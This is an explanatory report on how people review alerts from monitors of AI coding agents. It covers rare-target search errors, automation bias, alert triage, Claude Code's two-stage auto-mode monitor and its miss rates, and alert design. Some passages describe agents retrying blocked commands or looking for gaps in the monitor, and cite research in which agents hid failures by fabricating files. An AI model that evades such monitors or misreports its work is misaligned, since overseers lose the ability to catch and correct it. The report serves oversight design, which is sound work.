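People also miss rare things in images they can study for as long as they like. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools among pictures of other objects, and varied how often a tool was present. People missed a far larger share of the tools when tools were rare. This is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) reports that researchers have since found it in searches for driving hazards, skin lesions and cancers on mammograms. Wolfe's group repeated the experiment in 2007 with realistic X-ray images of baggage.

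The prevalence effect also occurs in professionals. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues reported it in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013). Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe compared how well mammography specialists found the same cancers during clinical work, where cancer is rare, and in a session where it was common. The trade report *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* gives their results.

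| Search | Missed when targets were common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Tools among other objects | 7% (present in 50% of images) | 30% (present in 1%) |
| Simulated baggage screening | 20% (present in 50%) | 46% (present in 2%) |
| Cancers on mammograms | 12% (high-prevalence session) | 30% (clinical work) |

The mammography result is closest to real work, but the specialists may also have read more carefully in the special session because it was not routine. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports some contrary evidence from an experiment in which people searched medical images for several kinds of lesion. Even novices did not miss the rare kinds more often. Errors were low overall, so the task may have been too easy to show a difference.

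At the invented company, 2% of alerts are true, the same share as in the baggage experiment and within the range where most studies find the effect. A more precise monitor should therefore help reviewers recognise the true alerts.

But some kinds of harm may remain very rare. In a phone game about airport screening, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found those 30 items only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. A reviewer who catches ten careless deletions a week might similarly overlook the year's only attempt to copy the customer database. The players faced no consequences for a miss, so the gap may be a different size for professional reviewers.

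### A stricter standard or a shorter search

When a reviewer wrongly closes a true alert, they may have read all the evidence and found it too weak, or they may have stopped before they reached the important part. Researchers explain these errors with two thresholds, one for how much evidence a person needs before saying "harmful" and one for how long they search before giving up.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each, people searched for targets that appeared in about half the displays in one condition and in few, most often 2% to 5%, in the other. Rarity shifted people's response bias towards "nothing there" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large change, but had no reliable effect on sensitivity, their ability to tell targets from everything else. The true shift may be smaller, because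 the largest shifts came from small studies and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data the researchers needed.

Suppose a reviewer at the invented company escalates 80% of true alerts and 20% of false ones, then becomes more reluctant to escalate but stays just as good at telling them apart. If the reviewer's miss rate rises from 20% to 46%, as in the baggage experiment, they will escalate only about 6% of false alerts, on the usual assumptions of signal detection theory. If the whole team changes this way, it will escalate about 27 cases a day instead of 87, and 16% of them will be harmful instead of 8%. The team's work will look better to the investigators who receive those cases, even though it now dismisses two more harmful actions a day.

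The shift is rational for a reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible and considers both kinds equally bad. When 2% of alerts are true instead of half, the odds against a true alert rise from 1:1 to 49:1, so this reviewer should require evidence 49 times as strong. But if missing a harmful action is 49 times as bad as escalating a harmless one, the reviewer should apply the same standard at 2% that they would apply at 50% if both mistakes were equally bad. Reviewers can't work this out unless the company tells them roughly how bad each kind of mistake is.

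There is also good evidence that people stop searching early when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes research in which people looked at fewer objects as targets became rarer. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of students searching 24 shapes for an occasional T or O. In the ordinary condition, the students missed 32% of the targets. They never looked at the target in 18% of the displays that had one, and in another 14% they looked at it but answered that it wasn't there.

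Some misses are simpler slips. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people get used to pressing the "absent" button and press it too soon. But haste can't be the whole explanation. Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010) quotes an experiment in which 98% of simulated bags contained a target. People became biased towards answering "present" and raised more false alarms, but they did not give that answer any faster.

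A company can check its own records to see why reviewers close harmful cases. If they do so without opening the relevant log, they are stopping early, and a better layout or a short list of required checks might help. If they open the log and still close the case, they need a clearer standard for what to escalate.

Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every display on whether the answer was right increased the shift by about one standard deviation. When targets are rare, feedback usually confirms that "nothing there" was correct, which teaches people not to expect a target. In some experiments without feedback, the effect disappeared. This may help explain why Layman and Roden found no clear loss of true alarms in their security experiment, where volunteers got no feedback. Their rarer condition also had 14% true alarms, well above the target rates in most search experiments.

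### Trusting automation that usually works

Dependable software can lead people to check it less, which researchers call complacency. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do several flight tasks by hand on a simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and occasionally missed a fault. People whose system was equally reliable throughout missed many more of its failures than people whose system alternated between more and less reliable periods. The problem disappeared when watching the gauges was the participants' only task.

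On this evidence, complacency depends on having other tasks. A programmer who answers email while three agents run is therefore at greater risk of complacency than a reviewer who only judges alerts.

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, because both involve paying too little attention to information that would reveal the software's mistake. People may fail to act when the software misses a problem, or follow its advice when it is wrong. The review found both tendencies in experts and beginners. Practice alone did not overcome complacency, and training and instructions did not prevent automation bias.

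Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, tested how well experience protects people from wrong advice. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI system, and some of these ratings were wrong. The group sizes below come from RSNA, the North American radiology society that published the study, and the results come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*.

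| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did equally well when the advice was right, so a hospital that checked only those cases would see no benefit from experience. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice much better, but they still gave the correct rating only 45.5% of the time, a rough estimate because the group had only five people. The table doesn't show how often the radiologists would have been right without advice, so we can't attribute the whole drop in accuracy to the software. Other results suggest that the software caused much of it. When it wrongly suggested a more suspicious category, inexperienced radiologists were significantly more likely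 than the others to follow it.

### Checking an AI agent's work

An AI agent usually gives its user a finished piece of work, with no second opinion to compare it with. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people who oversaw agents on tasks where some of the work contained silent defects, faults that produce no visible error. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but they never produced the evidence that would have exposed the silent defect. Sometimes they misread evidence they already had.

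Participants were also about equally confident on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely, so their confidence didn't indicate which work needed another look. A visible failure could make people check more thoroughly, but the effect didn't always last. The study had 36 participants, so it is better evidence of how oversight fails than of how often it fails.

The finding fits research that Mitchell and colleagues cite on experienced developers who supervise coding agents. They tended to assume that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both assumptions are reasonable most of the time. But suppose an agent's clean-up script also deletes records that the company must keep by law. If the tests only check that the script runs and frees up space, it will pass however often they are run. The reviewer has to ask what would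 look different if the work were wrong and then check for that, in this case by comparing the deleted records with the list of those the company must keep.

A log of the reviewer's activity can't show whether they did this. The study distinguishes between how well people think they are overseeing the agent, what they do, and whether those actions could reveal the fault. A company that counts clicks or minutes measures only what people do.

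### When a better monitor leads to less checking

When a monitor raises fewer false alarms and misses less harm, reviewers take its alerts more seriously (compliance) and check less of what it didn't flag (reliance).

At the invented company, the monitor misses 1.7 of the 10 harmful actions a day (17%). Suppose the programmers who run the agents notice half of those, so 0.85 a day get through. The company then installs a monitor that catches 90% and misses 1.0 a day. If the programmers now check so little that they notice only a tenth of the misses, 0.9 a day get through, slightly more than before.

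This reversal can happen only if programmers were fairly vigilant to begin with. Even if they stopped checking, the better monitor would still reduce harm unless they had been catching more than about 41% of what the old monitor missed. In Anthropic's permission study, people refused only 5% of the dangerous commands that the monitor allowed. Programmers may do better with their own projects, but keeping a worse monitor to keep people alert is unlikely to reduce harm.

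The calculation looks less favourable when the monitor breaks. If it stops working for a day in which there are ten harmful actions, programmers who still notice half of them stop five, while programmers who notice a tenth stop one. A company that improves its monitor therefore needs an automatic test for outages and someone whose job includes reading a sample of unflagged actions.

High precision could also change how reviewers judge alerts. When 2% of alerts are true, the usual danger is that reviewers dismiss a true one. If 98% were true, reviewers might confirm nearly everything, as people tended to do with the simulated bags, and nobody would correct the monitor when it blocked legitimate work.

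### Remedies that experiments support

Breaks are a sensible remedy for declining attention. *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time* cites research on breaks, including a 2011 study in which Atsunori Ariga and Alejandro Lleras found that briefly switching tasks kept detection from declining. This research doesn't establish the best interval between breaks in a SOC, so 30 minutes of live watching is a starting point. Breaks are less likely to help with the low-prevalence effect, since a rested reviewer still expects the next alert to be false.

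Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people who oversee agents and training them to recognise their own fatigue. Both ideas are plausible, but the paper doesn't test them. Rotation works like a break only if the next job is different, so moving a reviewer from one quiet queue to another changes little. Someone who rotates too often may also not know the new queue well enough to judge its alerts.

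The low-prevalence effect is hard to reduce. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they were right, though this also raised false alarms. Newly trained airport screeners also performed better in the stretch of rare targets that followed a burst. The feedback is useful because it comes when targets are common, whereas feedback on every ordinary case would mostly confirm that there was nothing to find. Planted test items work in a similar way, but Becker and colleagues found that they did not help people find a kind of target that was never planted.

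FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes a video surveillance simulation in which people also missed fewer threats when threats were more frequent. They missed about 45% when there were two threats in two hours and 25% when there were 25 threats. Most of the threats they missed were blatant, such as someone waving a knife.

The 1993 complacency experiment gives some support to varying the software's reliability, but a company can hardly let its monitor miss more attacks on purpose. Bainbridge had already warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures, because operators would stop trusting it. In experiments, giving reviewers false feedback that exaggerates how many threats they have missed has reduced the low-prevalence effect. But reviewers who discovered the deception would likewise have reason to doubt real corrections.

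Changing the question reviewers answer can also help. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the item that most resembled a target instead of saying whether a target was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, but it returned in another experiment when people then had to decide whether the item they had picked was really a target. The invented company could have reviewers pick the most suspicious alert in each batch of 20 and send it to an investigator without then making a yes-or-no decision about it. Investigators would handle about 20 alerts a day, most of them for harmless actions, and reviewers would miss one harmful action in any batch that contained two unless they could pick more than one alert.

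## Letting software sort alerts before people see them

If software removed some of the false alerts first, reviewers would have less to read and true alerts would make up a larger share of their queue. But sorting alerts means judging them, so every method takes some of the decision away from the reviewer. The amount ranges from very little, when software only removes duplicates, to nearly everything, when it blocks automatically.

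### From removing duplicates to blocking

When a rule fires 50 times in an hour for one laptop, software can remove the duplicates and show the reviewer a single alert with a count of 50. The reviewer then no longer judges whether the 50 events are the same. Suppose an agent runs one delete command on 50 different folders. Software that compares the commands but not the folders would treat this as one event, and a reviewer who saw no problem with the first deletion might never learn that the thirty-first removed the payroll records.

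Grouping combines different alerts that seem to belong to the same incident. An attacker might send a phishing email, log in with the stolen password and then copy files to an outside server. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) point out that each of these alerts may look unremarkable by itself. Grouping can therefore show reviewers an attack they would otherwise miss, and it gives them less to read. But the software also determines which alerts appear together, and reviewers are unlikely to look for one that it left out.

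DeepCASE, one system that Ndichu and colleagues describe, groups sequences of events that have similar histories, and analysts judge each group instead of each event. In its evaluation, the analysts' workload fell by about 90% and the system very rarely rated a risk too low. But a wrong verdict now applies to every event in its group. DeepCASE also needs past data before it is useful, and an attacker could in theory plant events that make an attack resemble something harmless.

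Ranking puts the alerts most likely to matter at the top of the queue. The score may combine the alert's severity with the importance of the computer, the user's access rights and any match with a known threat. The software closes no alerts, but its ranking determines which ones go unread when reviewers can't finish the queue. If reviewers at the invented company get through only 300 of the day's 408 alerts, the software has effectively closed the 108 it ranked lowest.

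A second, slower check re-examines each alert with more time or information and dismisses those that now look harmless, so reviewers never judge them. This check can lower recall by dismissing real problems, but it can't raise recall because it receives only what the first check flagged.

With automatic closing, software closes some alerts without human review, usually those it classifies as harmless with high confidence. Because missing an attack is far worse than reviewing a harmless alert, designers try to close as many alerts as possible while wrongly closing no more than a small, fixed share of the true ones. Ndichu and colleagues give less than 2% as the typical limit in working systems. The invented company receives 8.3 true alerts a day, so at 2% it would wrongly close one about every six days.

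Some medical software already screens patients on its own. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which software screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, and no specialist checked its results at the clinic. The software met the trial's preset targets but missed about one in eight people who had the disease.

With automatic blocking, software also chooses and carries out the response. People no longer decide whether to intervene, although they may be able to reverse the block later. Claude Code's monitor combines automatic blocking with a second check.

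### How Claude Code's monitor works

In auto mode, an action by the agent can go through three steps:

1. **Fixed rules.** Anthropic's configuration guide explains that a user's own rules come first if they forbid an action or require the agent to ask. A built-in list, the allowlist, then lets through harmless actions, and edits inside the project folder also skip the monitor. Users can add to the permitted actions, but auto mode suspends very broad additions, such as permission to run any shell command. Otherwise the monitor would never examine the commands that could do the most damage.
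2. **A fast first stage.** For everything else, including shell commands and web requests, the model gives a one-word answer, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. **A reasoning second stage.** If the first stage flags the action, the model examines the same information again. It compares the action with more than 20 rules against things like sending internal data outside or disabling logs, checks for exceptions, and then considers whether the user authorised it.

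Under the instructions, a question such as "can we fix this?" does not count as permission. The model must also judge each command by what it would do, so that an agent can't hide a deletion inside a harmless-looking script.

Most blocks go back to the agent without a reviewer seeing them. The agent usually finds a safer way to continue, though Anthropic says it sometimes asks the user for permission instead. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user to approve actions. If it is running unattended, it shuts down instead.

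With these limits, a wrong block does little harm, since the agent usually needs only one more attempt. But people also hear about few of the correct blocks. If an agent attempts one harmful action and moves on after the block, its user may never know. An agent that keeps trying may eventually succeed. If each version of a harmful command had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. The chance should be lower for an agent that repeats the same command, but it could be higher for one that looks for gaps.

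Anthropic tested the monitor on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real commands from employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The increase from 6.6% to 17% is only five or six more missed cases out of 52, so its size is uncertain. But misses also roughly tripled on the much larger set of generated leaks, which suggests the increase is real.

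If the invented company used only the first stage, its reviewers would receive about 8,500 false alerts a day. Adding the second stage reduces this to 400 but increases the number of missed harmful actions from 0.7 to 1.7 a day.

This is a good trade for most companies. Only about 1 in 7,800 of the alerts that the second stage dismisses is for a harmful action, compared with 1 in 10,000 of all the agents' actions, so reviewers would find little more by reading dismissed alerts than by reading actions at random. Reading them all would take about 1,350 hours a day at ten minutes each, and reviewers might well overlook the one true alert.

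The trade-off is worse where a single missed action could be disastrous. Anthropic says that auto mode can't simply replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually checks every action. A rule that always requires a person's approval for actions such as deleting a production database can address this. The rule applies before the monitor does, so it works even if the monitor would have allowed the action.

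### A randomised trial in breast screening

Error rates from test sets can't show how people will perform once software has sorted their work. The best evidence on their performance comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in southwest Sweden. European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or reading supported by AI.

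In the AI-supported reading described by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, which made up about 7% of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas on images scored 8 or higher.

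The last three rows of the table come from the trial's final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last round.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
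| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The 44% reduction is in readings, not hours, so the percentage of time saved may have been larger or smaller.

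The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading led to more interval cancers than double reading. The researchers decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial met its target. It did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes Gommers as saying that the study was not designed to show superiority.

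Screening found 76 more cancers in the women who had AI-supported reading, but they had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would therefore probably have been detected more than two years after screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most associated with unnecessary treatment, did not increase. Many of these women probably benefited from earlier treatment, but as Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

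The trial also changed two things at once. Having one reader for most examinations explains the reduced workload, but the additional cancers found may be due to the risk scores and the marks on the images. A hospital that used the software only to decide which examinations need a second reader might not find 29% more cancers.

### Why the trial worked

A radiologist still read every examination. The software decided only whether a second radiologist would read it too, not whether the woman was healthy. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* suggests why the radiologist's reading mattered. In a group of Norwegian women, the version used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected. A programme that automatically cleared everything below the top score could have missed about one in eight of those cancers.

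Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had read screening images for more than five years, and they often disagreed with the software. It classed about 1% of examinations as extra-high risk. The radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them. If they had recalled them all, hundreds more women would have had unnecessary further tests.

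The radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but they had instructions to read the images themselves before turning on the software's marks. This probably protected them somewhat against automation bias. But Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to influence them, and hoped that knowing how common cancer was in each group would make radiologists more willing to recall high-risk women and less willing to recall low-risk ones. This is a sensible response to the low-prevalence effect, as long as the scores are reliable.

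There was also a fallback. When the software failed to analyse an examination, which happened 342 times, the woman received ordinary double reading.

Other studies had similar results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a trial in which software replaced one of two radiologists without reducing the number of cancers found, and a Korean study in which detection rose by 13.8% when single readers had AI support. The review calculates a combined result for these studies and MASAI but advises against using it because the studies addressed different questions. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection was also higher with AI-supported reading in Denmark and Germany, but women there were not randomly assigned, so other differences may explain part of the increase.

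MASAI used one brand of software and one brand of mammography machine, in a country where few women are recalled, so the results may differ elsewhere. Applying them to other kinds of monitoring takes even more caution, because about 8 in 1,000 women in the trial had cancer, whereas 1 in 10,000 actions at the invented company is harmful. The closest equivalent at the company would be to have two reviewers for the highest-scored alerts and one for the rest, so MASAI doesn't support closing the rest automatically.

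### What researchers have tested in SOCs

Evidence about triage in SOCs is much weaker. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 studies of AI for screening security alerts and graded how realistic the tests were:

| Task | Studies | Real SOC data or use | Public datasets or detailed simulations | Limited tests or none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering out false alerts | 11 | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Ranking alerts | 26 | 2 | 19 | 5 |
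| Grouping related alerts | 30 | 0 | 29 | 1 |
| Language models that help analysts | 20 | 2 | 11 | 7 |
| Total | 87 | 9 | 65 | 13 |

Nine studies is a small number, and they vary in what they can show. The survey's authors wrote four of them and had colleagues without a conflict of interest grade those four. One describes a system that reduced false positives by 53%, and another describes a system that caught 99.6% of the most critical alerts. Both are good results, but the first has no long-term follow-up and the second comes from a single organisation. A fifth study only measured the alerts at one SOC and found that about 1 in 10,000 had a link to a real attack. If that is typical, the invented company's precision of 2% is generous.

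Two more studies are about assistants that help analysts investigate. In Microsoft's randomised trial of its own Security Copilot, 149 novices who used it worked 26% faster and were 7% more accurate, but participants knew whether they had it. In the other study, 45 analysts at one organisation sent 3,090 queries to the language model GPT-4 over ten months, most often to understand a command or to write text. They used it mainly to make sense of a case and seldom for high-stakes decisions.

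That leaves two peer-reviewed tests of sorting run by researchers unconnected with the survey. One is DeepCASE, which Ndichu and colleagues count as filtering because its main purpose is to shorten the queue. The other combined machine learning with a method for scheduling analysts' work and made the alert queue at one SOC more efficient.

Results from public datasets are hard to apply to a working SOC. Many datasets contain network traffic instead of alerts, and label events as attacks or harmless without recording what an analyst decided. No public dataset has everything needed to test alert ranking properly, including analysts' verdicts, details of their investigations and a long enough period to show change. Some researchers also train software on data from after the test period, which makes it perform better in the test than it would have at the time.

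Only one of the 87 studies tested its system in more than one environment. This is a serious gap because software can learn facts that are true in only one place. For example, it may learn that alerts about a certain computer are always harmless because the organisation uses that computer to scan its own network. Ndichu and colleagues advise treating published results as upper bounds on what a security operations centre can expect. A company should therefore compare the software's decisions with those of its own reviewers before letting it close any alerts.

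Even software that sorts accurately may not save time. Ndichu and colleagues propose a simple measure:

net investigation velocity = time by hand / time with AI

The time an alert takes with AI includes waiting for the software's answer, verifying it, switching between tools and doing whatever work remains. Suppose an alert takes 10 minutes by hand. With AI, the reviewer waits one minute for the answer, spends four verifying it and one switching tools, then does five minutes of other work, for a total of 11 minutes. Dividing 10 by 11 gives 0.91, and any figure below 1 means the software has slowed the reviewer down.

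### Does triage hide the important decision?

Keven Knight, the chief executive of Talion Cyber Security, argues that automated triage moves the risk of misjudging an alert to an earlier stage rather than removing it. An analyst who closed an alert was accountable and could explain the decision. It can be hard to find out why an alert never reached anyone when several tools filter and score alerts in turn, each built on different assumptions. A smaller queue then looks like success even if some of the missing alerts were real.

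Knight is right that this can happen, but it isn't unique to triage. The invented company's monitor raises no alert for more than 99% of the agents' actions, so software already makes most of the decisions before any triage begins. Rejecting triage for this reason would also mean rejecting the monitor, and people would then have to read 100,000 actions a day, which nobody can do.

A better answer is to keep the software's decisions open to checking. The company can rank alerts instead of deleting them, record every alert the software closes and let reviewers reopen it. Ndichu and colleagues recommend logs that nobody can alter and that list the factors behind each decision in a form investigators can understand. They also want the system to enforce limits on what the software may close, and regular tests in which people try to fool the software. The tests matter because an attacker who knows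 what the software classifies as harmless can try to disguise an attack to match.

A log of closed alerts helps only if reviewers check a sample of them in time to act on what they find. Reopening an alert a week later doesn't bring back an email that contained customers' data. Automatic closing is therefore safer for alerts about actions that the company can still reverse when reviewers check the sample, such as an unreleased file edit.

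If the company retrains the software using automatically closed alerts as examples of harmless ones, the software may learn to repeat its own mistakes. The log should record whether a person or the software closed each alert, so that the company can train the software only on people's verdicts.

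## Preparing reviewers and the information they are given

Even when software sorts the queue well, a person still has to judge the alerts that reach them. A reviewer with ten minutes per alert can't reconstruct what an agent has been doing all morning, so the decision depends heavily on what the alert contains. It also depends on the reviewer's skill, which can fade, and on whether the company lets them use it.

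### What an alert should contain

Mitchell and colleagues list what a person who approves an agent's actions has to keep track of, including the agent's goals, its plan, what it has already done and what might go wrong. The user who started the task may remember some of this, but a reviewer in a separate team knows none of it. The alert has to include the action and its consequence, what the user authorised, the evidence, what nobody has checked, how much time is left and what the reviewer can do.

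Suppose an employee at the invented company asks an agent to send September's delivery figures to a courier firm, and the monitor holds the agent's next step. A badly written alert might read:

> High risk (0.91): possible data exfiltration by Agent 14. Outbound transfer violates policy DL-7. Approve or deny?

The reviewer can't tell from this what would leave the company, who asked for it or whether it can wait. "Exfiltration", the term for smuggling data out, also suggests a verdict before any evidence. A better alert would contain this:

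| Part | Text of the alert |
|---|---|
| Action | Upload "orders_september" to a public link on an outside file-sharing site. The upload is on hold. |
| Consequence | Anyone with the link could read 2,140 customers' names and addresses. We could delete the link, but not copies that people had already made. |
| Authorisation | At 14:02 Priya Nair wrote: "Get the September delivery figures to the courier by five." She did not mention this site or customers' names. |
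| Evidence of harm | The site is not on the approved list. The file holds more than delivery figures. |
| Evidence against | The courier is a current supplier and received August's figures through its own portal. |
| Unknown | Whether the courier needs the names. The monitor could not open the file's second sheet. |
| Time | It is 15:10. If nobody answers by 16:30, the system refuses the upload and tells Priya. |
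| Options | Refuse; allow once; have the agent remove the names and use the courier's portal; ask Priya; stop the agent. |

The third option is probably the best. A reviewer who could only approve or deny would have to either expose the addresses or leave the courier without its figures.

The alert quotes Priya because a summary might be less exact about what she permitted, and misread permission caused most of the misses Anthropic examined in its own monitor. The description of the action should come from the system's log, not from the agent, because Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid their failures, for example by fabricating files. The alert includes a line for unknowns because a reviewer who sees no warning about the second sheet may assume somebody has checked it.

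Preparing and informing reviewers helps only if the agent can wait for their answer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build ways for agents to pause and request human input. It also makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for oversight along the whole chain when one agent delegates to another. An alert about a sub-agent should therefore also name the agent that gave it the task.

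### Choosing what to show

Longer alerts aren't necessarily better. In *ContextBuddy*, Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that learns which information analysts used in past investigations and suggests what to look at in a new one.

They first tested the assistant on simulated analysts, programs that had learned to classify network events from two public datasets. With the assistant's suggestions, these programs produced 35% to 80% fewer false positives on one dataset. But the assistant had learned from the same programs it was helping, and in about 15 cases a program changed a correct answer after taking a suggestion.

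Next came 13 people, 12 of whom had never used an intrusion detection system. Each classified four alerts in each of three conditions.

| | All the information | Only what the assistant selected | Free to switch between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 34 of 52 (65%) | 45 of 52 (87%) | 34 of 52 (65%) |
| Average time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |

People did best when they saw less information. The result is encouraging but fragile, because seven of the 11 additional correct answers came from one kind of alert, in which the software tended to mistake harmless traffic for an attack. Each person saw only one of these alerts per condition. Everyone also did the switching condition last, so tiredness may have lowered its score. Experienced analysts might already know what to ignore.

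The hypothetical company has to give its reviewers access to the full log, because the information selected for them might leave out a crucial fact. But it doesn't have to show the log on the first screen.

Singh and colleagues also showed people the evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending an answer, much as the courier alert does. They didn't compare this with giving a recommendation, so it's still unclear whether this helps.

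### What a confidence score means

The bad alert's score of 0.91 looks alarming, but a reviewer also needs to know how low a score can be before it is safe to close an alert. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, derive the answer from the costs of the two mistakes:

threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

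If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. This threshold works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 9 in 100 alerts with a score of 9% are attacks. Many detectors' raw scores aren't calibrated, so Chowdhury and Tanvir corrected them first.

They then compared three "interfaces", but nobody used them. Each was a fixed rule that software applied to a public dataset of network traffic. These are the results for one of the two detectors, with a false alarm costing 1 and a missed attack 10:

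| Rule | Missed attacks | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate at a raw score of 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Escalate at a raw score of 70% | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
| Escalate at a calibrated score of 9% | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

The third rule was bound to look good because the researchers scored it with the same costs they had used to set its threshold. It also escalated any alert with an uncertain score, from 45% to 55%, as a safety measure, but this never made a difference because those scores were already far above the 9% threshold. The paper includes a plan for a 40-person study to test whether analysts who see the better scores make better decisions.

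Most people would probably close an alert marked "12% likely to be an attack", although at these costs they should escalate it. An alert that includes a score should therefore also give the company's threshold for escalation.

### Why explanations can increase agreement with wrong advice

An explanation meant to help a reviewer find the monitor's mistakes can make them harder to find. Checking an explanation takes effort, and people often treat its presence as a sign that the software is competent. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as evidence of accuracy. An explanation may also be wrong only on the point that matters to the reviewer's decision.

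*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient. Its explanation still listed the carbohydrate saving and similarity of flavour for each replacement, so it looked as thorough as when the advice was right.

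Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which were meant to make them think first. They had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation | Advice and explanation with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
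| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced agreement with wrong advice, but people still did much worse on those questions than people with no AI. Forcing also didn't improve overall results. Based on the averages, people found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it when the advice was right, so some may have rejected good advice. This difference is a rough estimate and could be due to chance.

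The experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the explanations, because everyone who received advice also received an explanation. Some participants also saw how confident the AI was when it was unsure, and they did no better than those who saw only the explanation. This is another reason not to expect much from a score alone.

### What judging first costs

Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs. Their experiment supports judging first as one of several ways to make people think, but doesn't show that it is the best.

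The paper doesn't report decision times for the separate designs, so the only known delay is the 30-second wait. Over the invented company's 408 daily alerts, that would add 3.4 hours. If judging first added a minute to each alert, because reviewers had to record a view and then reconsider it, the company would need nearly seven more hours of reviewing a day, slightly more than one person's work.

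People rated the forcing designs as more complex than plain explanations (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but those differences could be due to chance. The dislike was clearer among people who said they enjoy demanding thought, even though they gained the most. These people still followed wrong advice 57% of the time with forcing, compared with 77% without it, so hiring thoughtful people doesn't solve the problem.

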